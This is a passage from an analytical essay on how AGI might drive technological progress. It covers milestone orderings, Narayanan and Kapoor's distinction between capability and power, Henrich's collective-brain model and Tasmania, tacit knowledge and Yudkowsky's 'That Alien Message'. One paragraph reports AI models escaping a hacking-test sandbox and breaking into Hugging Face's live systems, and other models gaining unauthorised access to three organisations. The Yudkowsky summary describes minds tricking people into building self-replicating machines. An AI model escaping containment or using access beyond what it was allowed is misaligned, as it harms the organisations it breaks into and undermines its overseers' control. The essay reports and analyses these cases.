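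*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) goes further, suggesting that AGI itself may first appear as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. OpenAI's five levels put the organisation last, but on this view an organisation of agents could come before any individual machine qualifies as AGI.

| Account | What comes first | What follows | What links them |
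|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Hassabis | General machine intelligence | Advances in every technology | Intelligence is the main limit |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating technology, including computers and brain scans | Human-level machines, then further acceleration | Each generation of tools speeds up the next |
| Drexler | Automated research tasks | Services that cover every task, with a general agent optional | Research divides into separate tasks |
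| Karnofsky | Automated science, general or not | Transformative progress | AI can do all the human work in research |
| OpenAI's five levels | Chatbots, reasoners, agents | Innovators, then organisations | Each ability builds on the last |
| OpenAI's research goals | Research intern | Automated researcher | Short supervised tasks lead to long unsupervised projects |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder, then AI researcher | Superintelligence, then industry | Faster AI research, then machine-directed factories |
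| *From AGI to ASI* | AGI | Superintelligence by up to four routes at once | More computing power gives more, faster and better agents |
| Imas and colleagues | Competence and coordination, as separate thresholds | Changes in wages, then in firms and employment | Firms compete and reorganise around what AI can do |

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AGI should not appear in such sequences. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability would produce sudden effects on the world, so businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

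They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some well-informed commentators called it AGI while others saw only a marginal improvement. If AGI were momentous in the way a nuclear explosion is, people would not need to argue about whether it had happened.

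Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate effect, mainly because diffusion is slow. Before an AI system can change an industry, somebody has to turn it into useful products, train people to use them, reorganise firms and settle the law. That process took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted. They accept that AGI might eventually produce growth of 10% a year, but they think that the slowest sector would hold back the rest and that science is not short of new findings.

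Good's order therefore leaves out most of the steps. A capable machine changes the economy only after people develop what Narayanan and Kapoor call complementary innovations, the products and working practices that make the machine useful. Nobody can tell in advance whether these will appear, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

#### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is a system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is its ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect it to. They use Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" as an example of mixing the two. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are forms of power, because a machine can do them only if someone gives it a budget and a laboratory.

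The general claim about AGI and technology depends on the distinction between capability and power. Its fourth premise is that a generally intelligent machine can quickly obtain whatever else progress requires, and obtaining things takes power. For example, a machine that can design a better battery still needs permission to build the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point mainly to safety. They think people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes, and businesses will have strong reasons to do so.

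A system's power does depend on how people design its environment, but a capable enough system can sometimes change that design. As 一色 recounts, in July 2026 several OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking skills exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had given them that access. They got it because they were capable enough to find the flaw. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations because a test environment was badly configured, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict.

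Skill at hacking gave the models access to computers for a few days. Getting the steel, land and planning permission for a power station, however, would take the cooperation of many people over a much longer period. The distinction between capability and power seems more defensible in that case.

#### Three families of definition

There are more than 20 definitions of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor group them by whether they concern a system's impact, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a serious flaw in each group.

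OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, requiring it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Critics of this definition agree that such a system would matter enormously, but say that the definition describes the state of the world and so cannot be tested in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should not and will not do. The standard also changes, because when machines take over some tasks, people switch to others, which then become the valuable work.

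Under definitions based on internal workings, a system counts as AGI only if it really plans, learns and understands causes as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe this, so they fall back on behavioural tests such as Turing's, and developers then build systems that pass without the understanding the test was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform some work long before it is humanlike in every respect, and therefore before it is AGI in this sense.

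Accounts of progress can also define milestones by behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between people and machines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. These scores are easy to observe, but developers can aim at them directly and end up with a system that does well on the exam but is of little use at work.

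These criticisms are stronger against AGI as a signal than against AGI as a cause. General capability could matter a great deal even if no one could say when a machine had reached it, just as the Industrial Revolution changed the world even though nobody could have named the day it began. Diffusion over decades would also be compatible with transformative progress, which requires only a lasting rise in pace. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly disagree with Good and Hassabis about speed and about how much of the outcome one can predict from the machine alone.

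#### Replies

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer paper on which the essay draws. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes that adoption has to be slow, pointing out that many professionals began using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. That is a fair point about simple uses, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has not changed how the hospital runs.

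A stronger objection, which follows from the order of milestones in *AI 2027*, is that AI research could speed up without wider diffusion because it takes place inside a handful of companies that already use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, writing that they could be wrong about recursive improvement and recommending systems to give early warning of it. But they add that definitions of AGI do not capture it. A company might build AGI and still be far from recursive improvement, or be close to recursive improvement without having built AGI.

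The two camps later wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, but that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement is more about whether strong AGI is coming soon than about what it would do. *From AGI to ASI* lists it as a real possibility that AGI's effects would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

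In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes how AI is diffusing within firms that have adopted it aggressively. Executives in several industries told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole had not. Instead, they said, the small teams caused political fights by encroaching on the work of the legal and marketing departments. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured the gains independently, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that reorganising firms would take longer than improving the technology.

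### What AI researchers expect after human-level machines

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. It has asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that global technological improvement will speed up dramatically as a result, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty years.

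In the 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers gave a 20% chance that a tenfold speed-up would follow within two years and an 80% chance that it would follow within thirty. The medians in 2022 were the same. The typical respondent therefore thought the speed-up would probably happen, but probably not at once. This view is far from *AI 2027*, where factories follow superintelligence within months, but it is also not especially close to the view that AGI is not a milestone.

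The survey has also asked about the argument for a version of the intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, roughly half of the respondents gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

How much this supports the general claim depends on what the respondents were told to imagine. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes laying bricks and running a chip plant, so respondents were assuming robots for physical and laboratory work, which a purely cognitive AGI would lack. A respondent who answered 80% on that basis might give a much lower figure for a machine that can only think. AI experts are also not necessarily experts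 on what limits progress in medicine or energy. The answers also predate the AI results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Orderings that events have contradicted

Kurzweil's predicted route to machine intelligence was wrong in one important respect. Developers built language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed scan of a working human brain or robots in blood vessels. The more general part of his order was more accurate, since cheap computing did have to come first.

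Drexler was right that AI could speed up AI research without an agent that rewrites itself. OpenAI's AI research intern does assigned tasks under human direction, which is close to what he described. He expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised services, but developers trained single models that could translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry, and later turned them into agents. Broad ability came earlier than he expected, and the specialised services are now often the same model with different instructions.

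AI has not reached OpenAI's five levels one at a time. *AI #196*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reports that by late November 2026 a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem. That is level 4 work by any reasonable reading, yet AI was still struggling with parts of level 3. When Mollick's team used Claude as a colleague in their group chat, it took orders from everyone, started threads and produced a lot of material, "with predictably confusing results". A system can evidently help to invent things before it is a dependable agent, at least where the work consists of reasoning.

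Some elements of level 5 also appeared early. Mollick had thought that people would need to design the organisation of AI agents carefully, as they would a company. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he admits he was wrong, because the models learned to organise groups of agents themselves. This does not amount to doing the work of a whole organisation, and his report on firms suggests that agents coordinate with each other better than they work with people. This mixed evidence is awkward for the theory of Imas and colleagues, because the coordination that would overcome the limit on firm size has to work in real companies, most of which still consist mainly of people.

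It is too early to judge their prediction about wages. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson observes that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, although AI has helped most with coding. He expects a large improvement in productivity to raise that total, but it would do so only if people wanted a lot more software once it became cheaper. A flat total could also mean that AI had made programmers more productive and demand had not kept up.

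If AGI has yet to arrive, the strict form of Good's order, in which major discoveries come only after general intelligence, has also failed. If Forrester is right that GPT-6 Astra only just qualifies, AGI arrived in September 2026, and nobody has yet shown that technological progress as a whole has sped up. A few months is far too short to expect that, except perhaps on the fastest forecasts. On either view, the breakthroughs so far come mostly from mathematics and software, where a machine needs little beyond a computer.

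The later steps of *AI 2027* remain untested because their dates have not arrived. The scenario places the superhuman coder in March 2027 and the robot factories in 2028.

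## Accumulated knowledge as a separate requirement

People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and sustained economic growth only about 250 years ago. If human-level intelligence were enough for rapid technological progress, people should have achieved it much earlier.

Prehistory probably offers the simplest reason to treat accumulated knowledge as a separate requirement. A hunter 100,000 years ago may have been as clever as a modern engineer, but she had no writing, mathematics or metalworking, and nobody to learn them from.

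The argument shows that something was missing, but not that it was knowledge. Early brains may have differed from ours in ways that size does not reveal. The oldest skulls of our species are longer and lower than modern ones, and the braincase seems to have reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether thinking improved as the shape changed. Even if it did, the first farms appeared more than 20,000 years after the end of that period.

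The climate may also have held people back. The last ice age was cold and erratic, and people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of its end. But the climate doesn't explain why roughly another 12,000 years passed before the Industrial Revolution.

There were also only a few million scattered hunter-gatherers, none of them full-time inventors, so they did very little research in total. Part of what they lacked may therefore have been a large amount of thinking, which a million copies of a machine would supply. Prehistory is good evidence that a human-level mind is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence about a very large number of such minds working together.

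### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his frequent co-author Michael Muthukrishna think inventions come from populations more than from gifted individuals. They call a population that shares what it knows a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, because a society doesn't depend on any one inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on any one neuron. People copy whoever seems successful, sometimes make a lucky mistake, and combine ideas that already exist. Over many generations this can produce tools nobody could have designed from scratch.

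The same paper lists three things that affect how well a collective brain works: how many people each person can learn from, how accurately they pass things on, and how much their ideas and methods differ. It also makes the bolder claim that large leaps usually come from luck and recombining existing ideas, and rarely from working out causes.

Knowledge can also be spread so widely that no individual has all of it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses cases in which only the group as a whole has the knowledge. A modern chip company is an example, because none of its employees could make a chip alone.

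If this account is right, much of what looks like individual intelligence is borrowed, as the case of the gifted Roman engineer suggests.

### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this account into a mathematical model. Suppose that N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and that all of them try to copy the best net-maker of the generation before. The typical learner falls short of her by an amount α. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, so a few of them end up better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

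Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant from the lopsided bell-like distribution Henrich chose for the learners' results. The first term is the loss from poor copying, and the second is the gain from copying somebody exceptional. The best net-maker is likely to be about β × ln N above the average, a gap that grows with the population, and the whole next generation starts from her level.

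The skill holds steady when the loss equals the gain, which happens when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, the exponent is 6.423 and N is about 616. With fewer than 616 learners, the nets get worse each generation, even though nobody has become less intelligent. A harder skill with α/β = 8 needs about 1,674 learners. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

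| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −1.21 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, but more slowly, and they gradually lose the harder one. A population can therefore improve some tools while losing others.

Intelligence still matters in the model. Henrich assumes it is equal across human populations, but α and β depend partly on how well people can work out what they are copying. If better learners halved α, the typical loss, while β stayed the same, α/β would fall from 7 to 3.5, and 19 people could maintain a skill that previously required 616. On this formula, a modest improvement in learning has the same effect as a very large increase in population.

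### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

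Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians themselves once had more tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Henrich mentions a rival explanation for the earlier fish bones, that they came from the stomachs of seals, and says that his argument does not depend on fishing.

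He estimates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians would have been learning any given skill, after leaving out children and allowing for men and women learning different things. Before the sea rose, their ancestors could also learn from people on the mainland.

Henrich argues that the missing tools would have been worth making in Tasmania's climate. He compares the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, who also lived largely by hunting seals but used bows, nets and barbed spears. They made arrows in a 14-step process that needed seven different tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

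Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this reading of the evidence. They say that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make: a person only had to break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. Meanwhile, the Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and teaching one another songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. Henrich's model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills first, so if Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, Tasmania is a poor example of it. Henrich also describes the canoes as crude rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues describe them as seaworthy.

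Vaesen and colleagues also question whether people learn in the way Henrich's model requires. In Vaesen's simulations, population size made no difference to skill if everyone copied the most common method, or if children copied only their parents. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by showing that if people copy their parents some of the time and the best practitioner the rest, skills change more slowly but the critical number of learners stays the same. But this still assumes that people who learn outside the family pick out the best practitioner. Vaesen and colleagues think it more likely that people copied others more or less at random, which produced no dependable link between population size and skill in the simulations.

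A smaller population might also cope in other ways. Learners could practise for longer. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90 because its net fishing has got worse. The group might accept the smaller catch, particularly if it had fewer people to feed.

Comparisons across societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard, its lead author, later co-wrote the critique, which counts eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two of them found the predicted relationship, and four of the others found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk, such as the danger of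 a failed hunt. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* calls the population-size hypothesis highly debated and notes suggestions that it works better for farmers than for hunter-gatherers.

These criticisms are much stronger against the claim that a population's size determines how much it knows than against the claim that populations depend on what they know. Each generation of Tasmanians learned to build canoes from the generation before, even if population size had no effect on how much they knew.

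### Experiments on groups and wheels

Laboratory experiments avoid relying on incomplete archaeological records, but they use simple tasks and students. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), players drew arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the procedure. The 366 players, all male students, were in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched a short video on how to make one of the tools, then played 15 rounds, and the computer scored his design by how much food it would catch. After each round he saw his teammates' designs and scores.

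Most players began with tools worse than the ones in the video. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16, the two largest sizes, had matched or improved on those examples and done better than the smaller groups. The two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of more people may level off fairly early, at least in a short game. Henrich told Science News the lesson was that "it's better to be social than smart". That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment varied group size but not the players' intelligence.

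In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. A later project to repeat well-known social science experiments reported replicating the original result. But Andersson and Read object to how the scores were analysed, so getting similar scores again may not answer their objection.

Experiments with other tasks have had different results. Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to use unfamiliar image-editing software over ten "generations", and those who could learn from five predecessors became more skilled than those who could learn from only one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) used paper planes and found that smaller populations improved their planes the most. Larger groups evidently help with some tasks, but not all.

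In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) studied both reasoning and group structure, using a task in which people and simple computer learners were combined to make virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to the innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large populations whose members were only partly connected did best, probably because complete contact makes everybody try the same thing.

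#### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology in order to improve it. They gave French students a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim, and the students tried to make the wheel reach the bottom as quickly as possible. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

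In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth scored 4.5, so the later students apparently understood the wheels no better than the earlier ones, even though their own wheels were much faster.

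In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. This made no clear difference to the wheel's speed, which depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the balance point is. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, probably because the theory led them to skip experiments that would have revealed the other factor.

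François Osiurak thought the test might explain the flat scores. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he points out that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, and that this answer was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. His team built a copy of the wheel and wrote a new test with 24 questions and no such option. This time, understanding increased along the chain as the wheels got faster.

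Osiurak takes this as evidence for the importance of technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of accumulating technology focus on teaching and imitation and neglect this ability. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd accept that it matters, but reply that acquiring skills without learning from others would take each person a great deal of time and energy. The increase in Osiurak's experiment also doesn't show whether better understanding produced faster wheels or students learned more because they inherited faster ones.

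The wheel problem may be too easy for the experiment to settle much. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports a Gothenburg rerun in which participants seemed to know from the start roughly where the weights should go. The chains of participants then mainly eliminated the less sensible arrangements, which is rather different from improving a technology.

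An engineer who knew the relevant mechanics could calculate a good arrangement without rolling the wheel once. Reasoning would then replace several generations of trial and error, but only because earlier people had discovered the mechanics. Intelligence and accumulated knowledge often work together in this way, which makes it hard to settle which of them drives technology.

### Intelligence as the driver

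The psychologist Steven Pinker gives intelligence a much larger role in the same history. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that humans evolved to live by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, but its prey would need many generations to evolve a defence. In Pinker's account, language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability because each made the others more valuable. For example, a hunter who can explain to relatives how to build a trap gets more use out of both the knowledge and the language.

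On Pinker's reading, accumulated culture is partly a product of intelligence, so it would be odd to treat the two as unrelated. Learning from accumulated knowledge also takes intelligence, which is why a chimpanzee couldn't learn chemistry from a library. But Pinker's explanation depends on language and cooperation as well, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that intelligence alone would have been enough.

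In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a bolder conclusion from the growth of the human brain, which is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. He argues that natural selection would have stopped favouring bigger and better brains if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before, but brains kept growing for a couple of million years. He infers that the returns to intelligence did not fall off sharply over that range, and that a fairly modest change in brain design separates an ape from a species that can visit the Moon.

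That is decent evidence that intelligence was useful to our ancestors. It is less clear what it was useful for, because learning from others also requires a good memory and the ability to follow a demonstration. Supporters of the collective-brain account can say that brains grew because there was more and more worth learning. The timing also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's argument. Stone tools changed very slowly during most of the period when brains were growing, and the fastest technological progress came long after brains had stopped growing.

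He could reply that prehistory is evidence only about human-level intelligence. If a machine were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, it might get far more out of the same knowledge than we can, and evidence about people would not reveal this. That is true, but prehistory then also gives us no reason to expect it.

### What a machine inherits

A prehistoric inventor started with whatever her group knew and could remember, while a modern AI model starts with a large part of everything people have written. The model doesn't have to repeat the 300,000 years of accumulation that came before it, so that period is a poor guide to how long a machine would take to make progress.

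Machines can also avoid the loss that Henrich's model describes. Copies of a trained model are exact, so α is zero and skills don't disappear when there are few copies. But exact copying also produces no lucky mistakes, so β is zero too and average skill stays the same. For skills to improve, the machines would have to try different methods on purpose. If they could identify the best method and all adopt it exactly, they would get the gain in the formula without the loss.

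AI agents would share knowledge much faster than people do. A surgeon spends years training each successor, while one AI agent can write down a lesson that a million others read within seconds. Lessons that cannot be written down can spread only when developers train a new version.

Each additional copy would help less than the last, though. In Henrich's formula, part of the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from a thousand learners to a million only doubles that part. The formula also assumes that learners vary independently. A million copies of one model may make many of the same guesses and mistakes, in which case they would count as far fewer than a million learners. Developers can get more variety by combining different models or giving copies different experiences, but nobody seems to know how much this would add.

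What the machines copy also matters. Vaesen's simulations suggest that a larger population doesn't help if everyone adopts the most common method. A model trained only to predict what people usually write would have a similar problem, because the usual method is often not the best one. Training it on checked solutions is closer to copying the best net-maker, and AI companies already do this in mathematics and programming.

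The limit that seems to have held back small prehistoric groups probably does not apply to machines in the same form. Anyone who expects the need for accumulated knowledge to delay machines has to identify knowledge that is missing from the record.

### Knowledge that people have not written down

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that researchers in Canada had built. Although the people trying to copy it were professional physicists with access to detailed descriptions, no laboratory in Collins's 1974 study got the laser working from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and even that was not always enough.

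Part of the difficulty was that the builders were unaware of some of what they knew. For instance, the wires from the capacitors had to be short. Some builders had kept them short without realising that it mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in a paper. A machine that had read every article on the laser would also have missed this requirement.

A very good reasoner might have worked out that the laser was failing because of the length of its wires, since physicists already understood that a wire's length affects how quickly current can flow through it. But there would have been many other possible causes, and the obvious way to rule them out is to build the laser and see what happens. Greater intelligence would probably shorten the search without removing the need for it.

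*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about whether AI can guide people through this kind of work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

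This result fits the idea that instructions are a poor substitute for practice, but it is not a very precise test. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Most importantly for the wider question, the trial tested only beginners working with a machine's help. An experienced biologist might benefit from advice that a beginner could not carry out, and a machine that controlled its own laboratory equipment would not need to explain every movement.

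Such a machine would still have to acquire the skill from videos, from watching people or from its own attempts. Attempts in a real laboratory take time, partly because cells take time to grow. But once one robot had the skill, a developer could copy it to others without anyone putting it into words. People cannot copy skills this way, which is why Collins's physicists had to talk to a successful builder.

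Tacit knowledge would therefore be much less of a barrier the second time. Copying would work best between identical robots in similar laboratories, but equipment and materials often differ in research. The initial learning could also take a long time if each field had to be learned separately, as Robin Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large library of skills would suggest. If a few general abilities were enough, a robot that had learned to grow cells might pick up the next technique quite quickly.

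### The burden of knowledge

Accumulated knowledge can also slow people down, because each new researcher starts with none of it and has to learn what earlier ones discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper on whether innovation is getting harder. As knowledge grows, researchers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field.

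Jones found in American patent records that inventors were getting older when they received their first patent, by a little over half a year per decade. They were also becoming less likely to move between fields and more likely to work in larger teams, as one would expect if each person knew a smaller share of what a project required.

Starting original work later can substantially reduce scientists' output. Suppose that scientists retire at 65 and that the age at which they begin original work rises from 25 to 30. Each loses five years of a 40-year career, so the same number of scientists would produce an eighth less research if nothing else changed. The harm from specialisation is harder to measure. A chemist and an immunologist may each have half of a solution but never meet, or may meet but not understand each other well enough to realise that their work fits together.

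Machines might escape much of this burden. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. Human scientists must each be educated separately, and their learning is lost when they retire. The same model can also be trained in both chemistry and immunology, so it doesn't need a collaborator to combine them.

A model can read a field's literature without mastering it. If it cannot retain anything new after training, as GPT-5 could not, it would also slowly have more to catch up on, because it would have to look up every important finding made since then and fit it into its working context. If machines made discoveries much faster than people do, the amount to catch up on would grow faster too, and they might have to specialise as people have.

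People who work with the machines would also still face the burden. If a regulator or a laboratory director has to understand a result before anyone can act on it, faster machines would give her more to read without helping her read faster. She could ask another machine to explain the result, but she would then need a reason to trust the explanation.

Jones's argument is about how much researchers must learn to reach the frontier, not how hard the problems there are. Even if machines escaped this burden of knowledge entirely, research productivity could still fall because the easier discoveries had already been made. Machines would first gain a breadth of knowledge across fields that no human specialist has had time to acquire. That breadth would be most valuable where the parts of a solution have already been published but nobody has combined them.

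## What reasoning can find without new experiments

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. He saw no patients and did no laboratory work. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, he combined findings from roughly 60 papers he had read. Some showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less prone to tighten. The others showed that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and over-reactive vessels. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other.

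Every link in his argument came from an experiment, but the conclusion could still have been wrong. The effect on the blood might have been too small to matter, or thick blood might have been a result of the disease rather than a cause. Rereading the papers could not rule out either possibility. Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients fish oil or olive oil and exposed them to cold. Those on fish oil generally went longer before an attack, but the oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness. The trial supported Swanson's idea but was too small to settle the matter.

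AI models can look for such links in far more papers than Swanson could read. GPT-5 found solutions in existing papers to ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed online as open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly announced that it had solved them itself. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful, and a mathematician could confirm each find by reading the proof.

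Medicine has no such shortcut. A thousand drugs and a thousand diseases make a million pairs, so a model that flagged one pair in a hundred as promising would give doctors 10,000 ideas to test. Unless the model could also rank them very well, the number of trials doctors could run would soon limit progress.

### How much a few observations can tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the evidence it already has. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second, either brighter or dimmer. Over about six weeks, the flickers form a picture of some 4 million bits. Another picture follows ten years later, then another. From the first, physicists guess that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space. They work out some of its laws of motion from the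 second, have to correct those laws after the third, and by the fifth can predict almost exactly what will arrive.

The senders turn out to be not very intelligent beings who are running our universe as a simulation. To them, the signals that reach Earth once a decade are successive frames of a film. A fast machine watching people would be in the same position as the humans in the story, with years to think between frames. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

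Yudkowsky accepts the objection that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, but he puts the limit very high. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Scientists use their data far less efficiently than this.

That calculation assumes that the bits are relevant. Yudkowsky mentions that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, but this is a bigger problem for his apple example than he allows. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's correction to Newton's gravity is about one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, that is about a millionth of a millimetre, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. The film would look the same under either theory. Yudkowsky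 says only that the machine would consider general relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one, which is easier to believe. The machine could list it with many others that fit the film, but would need different evidence to choose between them.

Sometimes that evidence already exists. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and in 1915 Einstein showed that his own theory gave the right drift. This is a good example for Yudkowsky, because the observation was more than fifty years old. But Einstein's theory also predicted how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to photograph stars during the 1919 eclipse to test that prediction.

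Experiments also matter more at the end of Yudkowsky's story than its moral suggests. The humans read a handful of alien physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They work out the alien equivalent of protein folding by thought and simulation, then send instructions to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better ones. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. The humans still need the aliens' data and equipment, and a mixture that works. Chemists' plans often fail for reasons nobody had written down, and Yudkowsky assumes that enough thought would anticipate them all.

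### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

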